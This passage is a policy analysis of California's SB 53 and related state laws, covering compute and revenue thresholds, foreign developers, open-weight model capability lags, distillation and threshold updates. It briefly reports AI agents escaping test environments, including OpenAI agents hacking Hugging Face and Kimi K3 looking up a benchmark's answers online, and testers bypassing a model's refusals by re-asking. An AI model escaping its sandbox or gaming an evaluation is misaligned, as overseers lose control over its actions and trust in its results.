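The same Brookings article states that no current foundation model meets the compute threshold, which it places "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. That was already wrong when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Grok 3 had passed the threshold seven months earlier, and Grok 4 had used about five times the threshold amount of compute. The claim also contradicts the estimate of five to eight companies, because if no model had passed 10^26, there would be no frontier developers for the law to cover yet.

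The number of models above the threshold now is harder to determine. Singer and Phillips-Robins reported only a few in October 2025. Extending past trends, Epoch AI projected around 30 by the start of 2027, counting only models it considers notable. Developers also disclose less about their largest models than about smaller ones. Epoch AI had to estimate compute from benchmark scores for some of the 33 models it had identified above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25.

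The number of covered companies will probably grow more slowly than the number of models above the threshold, because a developer that has passed it once will usually pass it again with its next flagship model. xAI, for example, had trained at least two frontier models by the summer of 2025.

### What the companies' own conduct suggests

A company knows its own training compute, so its behavior can be better evidence of whether the law covers it than an outside estimate. But publishing a safety framework doesn't by itself show that a company is covered. Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all published one before SB 53 became law, following the voluntary commitments made in Seoul, so Cohere's framework doesn't mean that the company has $500 million in revenue.

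A framework written to comply with SB 53 is much more informative. Anthropic published one, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Publishing it amounts to acknowledging that Anthropic passes both tests, and is stronger evidence of the company's status than the Speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI has also acted as a covered company. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a model without the safeguards its framework promised. OpenAI disputed the accusation and said it was confident it complied with the law.

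A later incident is weaker evidence about which companies are covered. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the state said that this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That threshold is about how serious an incident must be, not compute or revenue, so the state's answer doesn't mean that OpenAI is outside the law.

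New York's register should eventually be the best way to check which companies are covered. Companies have until January 1, 2027 to file, so a name missing in early December may only mean that the company hasn't filed yet. After the deadline, the entries to look for are Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and ByteDance. A filing by any of them would largely settle whether that company meets the compute threshold. A missing entry would be harder to interpret, since the company might be below the threshold, read the law differently, or be ignoring it.

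### Reaching a foreign developer

According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, SB 53's definitions do not depend on where a developer has its headquarters or trains its models, so a company in Hangzhou or Paris can be a frontier developer. New York's law can also cover such a company if it offers its model to people in the state.

A court also needs authority over the company. Under the US Constitution, a state's courts can generally hear a case against an out-of-state company only if the company has deliberately done business in the state and the case arises from that business. A Chinese developer that sells subscriptions to Californians or signs contracts with businesses in the state would probably meet this test. The argument for jurisdiction is weaker if the developer only posts its weights on an international website, even though the statute treats this as deployment, because the developer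 would argue that it did not seek out California in particular.

If California's attorney general believed that ByteDance had trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and had published no framework that met SB 53's requirements, the first difficulty would be proving the compute figure. The training records would probably be in China, and Chinese law bars companies from giving data stored there to a foreign court without government approval. The attorney general might have to rely on published parameter counts, former employees or records from cloud providers outside China.

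The state would also have to formally serve the company with the lawsuit. If it could not serve a representative or subsidiary in the United States, it would normally have to go through the Chinese authority designated under the Hague Service Convention, because China does not accept service by mail. This can take many months. If the company then failed to appear, the court could enter a default judgment against it.

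Collecting the fines would be even harder. SB 53's fines are civil penalties, and courts generally refuse to enforce penalties owed to a foreign government, so California would need to find assets in the United States. Alibaba sells cloud services from American data centers, and ByteDance kept a minority stake in TikTok's US business. But the affiliate rule only combines a group's revenue and doesn't make every company in the group liable for the developer's fines. California would need to show that the developer itself owned the assets or persuade a court to disregard the separation between the companies.

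For a company with substantial American business, a public dispute with California or New York may matter more than a $1 million fine. A lab with no US staff, property or paying customers has much less to lose. The duty to publish a framework doesn't pass to the American companies that host its open-weight models, because those companies didn't train them.

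## Capable developers that the tests leave out

The compute and revenue tests exempt two kinds of developer from publishing a framework. The first passes 10^26 operations but has no more than $500 million in revenue, and still has the lower tier's duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. The second never passes 10^26 operations and has no duties, however much it earns. Whether these exemptions matter depends on how capable the exempt developers' models are and whether a framework would change their behavior.

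### Well-funded labs with few sales

Nobody has publicly identified a developer in the lower tier, so the history of two larger labs gives the best idea of what such a developer could build.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company's annualized revenue grew from about $100 million at the start of 2024 to about $1 billion a year later. Steady percentage growth between those figures implies revenue of about $390 million for 2024. If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would probably have fallen below its revenue threshold and had no duty to publish a safety framework, though it had already published one voluntarily. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

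xAI passed 10^26 operations within two years of its founding. Without SpaceX's revenue, it too could have been in the lower tier.

Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, has far more capital than sales. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reports in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the company had $105 million in revenue in 2025. Investors valued it at $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and at about $65 billion by mid-July. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, its revenue will first exceed $500 million in 2028, and it will meet the revenue threshold in 2029. Until then, it could train a model of any size without having to publish a framework, unless it gains an affiliate with higher revenue.

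### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Z.ai and most other leading open-weight developers appear to be below the compute threshold, which exempts them from the lower tier's duties as well, but their models are close in capability to the best models of a few months ago.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2, effectively tied with Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which scores 147.4. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one-eightieth as much compute to train as Grok 4. The estimate for Grok 4 is very uncertain, but the comparison shows that training compute is a poor guide to capability when models are released even a few months apart. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scores about 15 points higher than the original GPT-4, though it took less than a quarter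 of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

Several groups measured in 2026 how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI used its own index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he counted the time from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. CAISI ran its own tests of GLM-5.2 and also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

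| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best available since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days by December 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo | General | 175 days when the weights came out |
| CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
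| CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

Much of the variation probably comes from the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, and the questions can leak into its training data.

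Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on a public set of high-school mathematics problems. But on a private CAISI benchmark, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 41.7% against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. The private result is better evidence, so a lag of four to eight months is probably more realistic than the two months that Raschka's method gives for Kimi K3.1 Pro at release.

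The lag behind the leading labs' internal models is even longer. Raschka points out that those labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

Not all of these models come from small developers. Amazon, one of the world's largest companies, developed Ergo, the leading American open-weight model on Raschka's measure. Raschka's catalogue lists Ergo with 55 billion active parameters, so it would need about 300 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. If Amazon has trained nothing larger, it has no duties under the three laws.

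### What the lag means for hacking

Governments have tested open-weight models for hacking more than for any other danger. A model that is only a few months behind another can still be much less capable, as AISI and CAISI found when they jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how the model performed when attacking a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

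The institutes also asked the models to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models wrote exploits of this kind for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 wrote none.

Kimi K3 was therefore well behind. Even so, AISI and CAISI concluded from its result on the simulated network that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial network access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

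These comparisons also understate how close open-weight models are in practice, because the institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Most people can only use those models with the safeguards on, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model without safeguards.

Other results suggest that open-weight models are already useful to attackers. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes long hacking tasks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some of them in early 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3 did so a few months later. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, before users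 received the update.

Price matters because an attacker can make more attempts with a cheaper model. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model was much better at hacking, even though the company had tried to limit this. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported results from Moonshot's own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws:

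| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |

According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks but left its general coding skills in place. The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, but the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3. Finding and exploiting a flaw draws on the same skills as understanding and fixing a program, so a developer probably cannot remove much hacking ability without also making the model a worse programmer.

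A later government test supports Moonshot's finding that the released model is still good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network, but no open-weight model had reached this level before. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November.

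Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably below the compute threshold, but this is less certain than for Moonshot's earlier models. It builds on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, with much more reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If Kimi K3 activates the same share of its parameters as Kimi K2, pre-training alone would need about 185 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The compute for the additional reinforcement learning is harder to estimate.

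### Capability without a large training run

Distillation is one reason developers can build such capable models with relatively little compute. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used networks of intermediaries to get around geographic restrictions and hide who was querying the models.

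Training on this material takes very little compute. Suppose a developer collects 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers and uses them to train a model with 32 billion active parameters. The usual formula gives:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^10 ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 operations

That is about 0.002% of the threshold. The developer still has to pre-train its own model first, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2. Distillation can then give that model skills that another company paid a great deal to develop.

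The agencies say distillation gives these companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower costs. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. If the allegation is correct, Moonshot had about five weeks to collect the data and train on it, so the data probably went into the final stages of training.

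The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, which is a stronger claim than that it saves time and money. High query volumes alone would not prove it, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have also published substantial technical work of their own.

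Distillation may also limit how far a follower can get. The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 trailed so far behind American models at writing exploits. This may be because American developers block many requests for hacking help, which leaves fewer good examples to copy. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro's rapid improvement suggests that Moonshot found other ways to build the skill.

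### The argument that the tests miss real risk

Governor Newsom made a similar argument before SB 53 existed, in his September 2024 message vetoing SB 1047. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," and that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous." He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

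A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The two decisions are easier to reconcile because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, while SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties. But SB 53 still leaves out the models that worried him. Smaller general-purpose models fall below the compute threshold, and specialized ones, such as a model that only designs proteins, do not count as foundation models under the law.

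Evidence from 2026 supports part of his warning. Models that are probably below the threshold can now do things that only the most advanced closed models could do a few months earlier. The best closed models have stayed ahead in every government comparison, so these evaluations do not show that smaller general-purpose models are more dangerous than the largest ones from the same time. The evaluations did not cover specialized models.

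Open weights can make a model riskier than its test scores suggest. A company that runs a closed model can watch for attacks, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, though they may not need to. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks in CAISI's safeguards test. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again.

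Besides being misused, a model may escape its restrictions. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped a restricted test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. California might not have counted this as a critical safety incident, but a developer below the compute threshold would not have to report even a much more serious escape.

The revenue test is also more likely to miss the developer of an open-weight model than the developer of a closed model with as many users. If the license allows it, other companies can sell access to an open-weight model without sharing the income with its developer. The model can therefore reach millions of people while earning its developer little, whereas a closed model with the same number of users would probably bring in much more.

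### The case for the exemptions

Supporters of the current tests can reply that new dangers appear first at the covered companies, and the evidence so far supports this. In April 2026, AISI recorded two of its largest jumps in AI hacking ability, both from closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Because Anthropic and OpenAI are large frontier developers, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release such models. These summaries give the public some warning before an open-weight model reaches the same level.

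AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. Four to seven months is enough for a large company to fix its most exposed systems, if it acts on the warning, but it is much less useful to a hospital or town government with old software and few technical staff. AISI's estimate was also higher for most of 2025, at 6 to 10 months, although its test of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the gap has broadly held since the estimate fell.

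Open-weight developers can also learn from what the leaders publish, including which abilities to test for and how to reduce them. For example, Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, removed training data and reported the results, though no US law appears to have required it to. But this learning is voluntary and uneven. CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Open-weight developers can copy some of the leaders' protections, such as filtering training data, but they can't monitor people who run the model on their own computers.

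The burden on small teams is a stronger argument for exempting some developers than others. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of work that broad rules could discourage. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa use a model small enough to run on a phone to identify cassava diseases. Most such models are too narrow or too small for any plausible version of these laws to cover, but Mozilla's third example, a Swiss national language model, is harder to separate from riskier models.

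A Swiss public consortium trained the larger version of Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is slightly more than Kimi K2.5 took, although Kimi K2.5 is much more capable. A compute threshold low enough to cover Kimi K2.5 would therefore have covered Apertus too. This is a good reason not to simply lower the threshold, and it is why some proposals use a different test.

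The argument about burden is weak for richer companies. Amazon and Alibaba can easily pay for a framework. Z.ai has only $105 million in revenue, but it is worth $65 billion, so it can raise money for safety staff.

Open-weight models have benefits that a law should not destroy. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks and some kinds of safety research. The Decoder reports that the AI platform Hugging Face used open-weight models while fending off an attack, and Moonshot argues that they help more organizations inspect their own software. However, these benefits are mainly reasons not to ban open-weight releases. Developers required to publish a risk assessment could still release their models, although the cost might discourage some of them.

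The final reply is that California could struggle to bring a foreign lab such as DeepSeek or Moonshot before a court and collect a fine, so requiring these labs to publish frameworks might achieve little. This argument does not apply to the American labs that might be in the lower tier, or to American companies that release open weights, such as Amazon and OpenAI.

China's government could have more influence over Chinese labs than any US state. In October, the government proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws, ChinaTechNews reported. The draft was still open for comment, and it was unclear how the rules would apply to a general-purpose model that anyone can download. Mozilla says policymakers in Washington debated banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

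### What a framework could do for an open-weight release

Several parts of an ordinary safety framework, such as monitoring users and responding to incidents, depend on control that a developer gives up when it publishes a model's weights. A framework could affect an open-weight model mainly before then, so its most important commitments would concern the decision to release the weights.

A framework could usefully commit a developer to let outsiders test a model and to wait for their results before publishing the weights. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its own service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23, so at least small-scale outside testing is practical before an irreversible release. Moonshot left a similar gap of about twelve days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but AISI did not publish its comparison of that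 model with Mythos 5 until December, a month after the weights came out.

The developer could also promise to test a version of the model without its refusal training, because attackers will be able to remove that training. It could state in advance which results would lead it to withhold the weights. Moonshot already has an informal rule of this kind. It aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." Such a rule would become binding if a large frontier developer put it in its SB 53 framework.

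A commitment like Moonshot's might prevent little. Its rule compares a new model with the best existing ones, so the level it permits rises whenever a leading lab releases something better. The rule allowed Moonshot to release a model that solved 81% of its hacking tasks, up from 33.3% for the previous version, because Moonshot judged that the best closed models were still ahead. SB 53 would not have stopped this release, since it lets developers set their own limits.

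A framework would probably add more where a developer has disclosed little. Moonshot's published measures for Kimi K3.1 Pro focused on hacking, but a framework must address catastrophic risk more broadly, including biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. A framework would have required Z.ai to explain how it assessed the danger before publishing the weights, but not to change those answers.

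The exemption for well-funded American labs is therefore harder to defend than the one for Chinese developers, even though Chinese models are the more immediate concern. An American lab above 10^26 operations already has some duties under these laws, and a state can take it to court. A framework that costs $2 million a year, as in the earlier example, would also use at most 0.1% of what Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI have each raised.

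## Keeping fixed thresholds current as training grows

The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million stay fixed until a legislature changes them, but training runs, algorithms and company revenues change every year. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators update compute thresholds as the technology and the market develop. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments by the legal think tank LawAI on the draft of California's expert report, calls fixed numbers "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete." California responded with a yearly review that can only recommend changes.

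### Why 10^26 drifts in two directions

As training runs grow, more models cross the threshold each year. Epoch AI's projections assume that the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that used 3 × 10^25 operations to train its biggest model would use about 1.4 × 10^26 a year later. Total AI computing capacity has also grown, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

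A model trained with just over 10^26 operations falls further behind the leaders as training runs grow. Grok 3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations in February 2025. If the largest run kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would use about 10^28 operations by February 2027, 100 times the legal threshold.

Better algorithms work in the opposite direction, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, the compute needed to match a model that once took 10^26 operations is:

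C = 10^26 ÷ 2^(t/16)

where t is the number of months since then. The threshold dates from October 2023, about 37 months ago, so a model as capable as a 10^26 model of that time would now need about 2 × 10^25 operations. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If efficiency doubled every 8 months, the figure would be about 4 × 10^24, close to what several Chinese developers used for their models of 2025 and early 2026.

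These two trends require opposite corrections, so no single new threshold can solve both problems. Raising the threshold would keep the law focused on the largest models but would miss more of the efficient ones. Lowering it would reach the efficient models but also cover many that are neither advanced nor dangerous.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026, Michelle Lopes Maldonado calls covering too many developers a "compliance tax" on those whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and warns that covering too few leaves risky systems outside the law. The first concern is weaker under California's law than she suggests, because a small developer that crosses the 10^26-operation threshold takes on only the lower tier's duties.

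Maldonado also lists several ways to make a smaller model from a powerful one. In distillation, the compute used to train the teacher model isn't counted if another company trained it. But quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and pruning, which removes some of them, both start from the finished model. SB 53 adds the compute used for "material modifications" to the compute already used, so a developer that shrinks its own frontier model in these ways still has a frontier model.

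### How many models will pass the threshold

Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how quickly the number of models above 10^26 will grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects each year's largest training run from hardware spending, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then spreads the year's other models below that maximum in the pattern seen since 2010 and counts those above each threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) also estimates how new releases are spread across levels of compute.

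| Forecast | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The range from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is a 90% interval, while Epoch AI's low and high figures come from separate scenarios. In the low scenario, spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion, and only one or two developers keep investing at that scale. In the middle scenario, past trends continue and spending reaches $200 billion. In the high scenario, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030.

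If the number of models grew steadily between Epoch AI's two middle figures, it would reach roughly 120 at the end of 2028. That is higher than the other forecast's median of 81 but within its range. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

The number of models identified so far falls short of the middle projection of about 10 above the threshold by the start of 2026. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, last updated around mid-2025, includes only two with estimates above 10^26, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Grok 4 brings the total to three. However, 8 of the 33 models on the list have no compute estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the true number could have been higher.

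The projection of 30 models by January 2027 is also hard to explain. If the four clearest cases were the only companies past the threshold, they would need to average more than seven separate training runs above it. Either the projection is somewhat high, or companies whose totals are unknown have also passed the threshold.

The legal count could still exceed Epoch AI's, which leaves out models that are not notable and treats all versions built on one training run, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as a single model. SB 53 requires a separate transparency report for each substantially modified version of a frontier model, so a developer may have to file several reports for what Epoch AI counts as one model.

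### More models need not mean many more companies

Five companies that each complete four training runs a year above 10^26 operations would add 20 frontier models annually but no new developers. Their paperwork would increase, but one framework can cover all of a company's models.

The number of companies will grow mainly as training gets cheaper. If the price of compute fell by 30% a year from Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million, 10^26 operations would cost about $24 million in 2027 and $17 million in 2028. Many companies outside the AI industry could afford that.

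At those prices, the compute test would filter out fewer developers, so more cases would depend on the revenue test. A start-up that trained such a model would enter the lower tier, whereas a bank or carmaker that did so would immediately need a framework. The upper tier could then include wealthy companies that are well behind in AI, which the compute test now largely prevents.

### The $500 million line moves too

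SB 53 does not adjust its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, that amount would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, so the law would gradually cover smaller companies.

Growth in AI revenue matters much more. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a summary of investor Nathan Benaich's yearly AI review. Few companies will grow that fast, but a lab that tripled its revenue each year would go from $50 million to more than $500 million in just over two years. For successful labs, the revenue test therefore mostly delays the duty to publish a framework.

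Falling prices can have the opposite effect. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. According to PyTorchKR's summary, the cost of running models with the same benchmark score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. If a company that earned $500 million from an AI service kept selling the same amount at the same quality and cut its prices in line with that cost, its revenue from the service would fall to about $40 million after a year.

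When AI prices fall, companies usually sell more and offer better models, so their revenue doesn't necessarily fall. But $500 million in sales now represents far more AI use than it did a few years ago, so a developer with low prices could serve a very large number of people and stay under the threshold.

### A threshold tied to the largest training run

A relative threshold would cover any model trained with at least a set fraction of the compute used for the largest run so far. Suppose a regulator set the fraction at one-tenth and used Grok 3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations as the starting point. The later rows are hypothetical and assume that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year.

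| February of | Largest run | Relative threshold | Would a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 2026 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^26 | No |
| 2027 | 9.7 × 10^27 | 9.7 × 10^26 | No |
| 2028 | 4.5 × 10^28 | 4.5 × 10^27 | No |

This rule would have been stricter than California's in 2025 and more lenient from 2026 on. In 2025, it would have covered GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train.

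The main advantage of setting the threshold relative to the largest training run is that the number of covered models would stay manageable. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, only 11 notable models released in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, although the total number of models above 10^26 operations would have passed 200 by then. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 14 to 16 new models a year above that one-tenth level through 2028.

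But the rule would make a developer's status depend on its competitors. If four developers had each trained a model with 10^27 operations and a fifth then used 2 × 10^28, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^27 and exclude the other four, even though their models would be no safer than before. A regulator could limit this effect by averaging the largest runs of several developers, or by keeping a model covered once it had qualified.

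Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. If the law required developers to report their totals confidentially, the regulator could publish a single threshold each autumn for the following calendar year.

A relative threshold adjusts only for larger training runs. As the threshold rises, it would exclude even more of the models that become capable through better algorithms. The 2027 threshold in the example is about 160 times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5.

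The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Maldonado cites this power as an advantage over SB 53 and wants Congress to have CAISI develop a federal definition that changes with the technology.

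### What California's review must consider

The California Department of Technology must report to the Legislature by January 1, 2027 and every year after that. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the instructions. The department has to recommend whether and how to update three definitions, and the statute gives each one an aim:

- "frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development;
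- "frontier developer" should apply to developers that are themselves at the frontier; and
- "large frontier developer" should apply to well-resourced frontier developers.

The first aim supports raising the 10^26 threshold as training runs grow, because a model trained with 1% of the largest run's compute is hard to call a frontier model. The department could also read "frontier" as referring to capability, which would support covering smaller models that perform as well as large ones. The second aim supports Curl's proposal to leave out companies that only fine-tune someone else's model.

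The department must consider thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance and regulations. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. It must also consider comments from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. The other three criteria are how early a developer can know its status, how simple the test is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

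| Criterion | Compute test | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| Early determination | Good: developers plan large runs in advance. Weaker for those that build on another company's model | Good: the relevant year has ended. Weaker in the first weeks of January and after a takeover |
| Simplicity | Fair: simple for pre-training, unclear for synthetic data, recomputation and other companies' training | Good for a stand-alone company, fair if control of an affiliate is in dispute |
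| Outside verifiability | Poor: developers need not publish totals, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 3 to 30 | Good for listed companies, poor for most private ones |

The revenue test scores better on simplicity and outside verifiability, but none of the three criteria measures how well a test tracks risk. A review that gave them the most weight would therefore favor tests that are easy to apply over tests that find dangerous models. A relative compute threshold would score worse than the current one on early determination unless the state announced it in advance.

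The department could improve the compute test's scores without changing the numerical threshold by recommending a definition that specifies whose training counts and how to treat recomputation and synthetic data. Requiring developers to disclose their compute totals would improve verifiability more, but that would be a new duty, and the department's mandate covers only the definitions.

### Where the first review stands

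The California Department of Technology invited comments on each definition through an online form and said it would consider only those received before June 1, 2026. Its privacy notice allows it to publish all responses with the senders' names. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, showed no report on file in August. As of early December, neither the first report nor the comments appear to be public.

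Another state report came out on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced its recommendations, which came from the Government Operations Agency after it consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. The agency proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. The report is separate from the threshold review, although the Department of Technology is part of the same agency. If the Legislature adopted the baseline standards, the two thresholds would matter less.

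The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, appeared eight days earlier. Its summary treats scope as a choice to make at the beginning of implementation, because early decisions will shape how California manages AI risks "for years to come." The summary proposes no new value for either threshold, but it describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Missing reports from a dangerous developer would leave a gap in that evidence, which is worse than the small burden of a few unnecessary reports from harmless developers. On that reasoning, California should be slower to raise the 10^26 threshold than the growth in models alone would suggest.

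### Who can change the numbers

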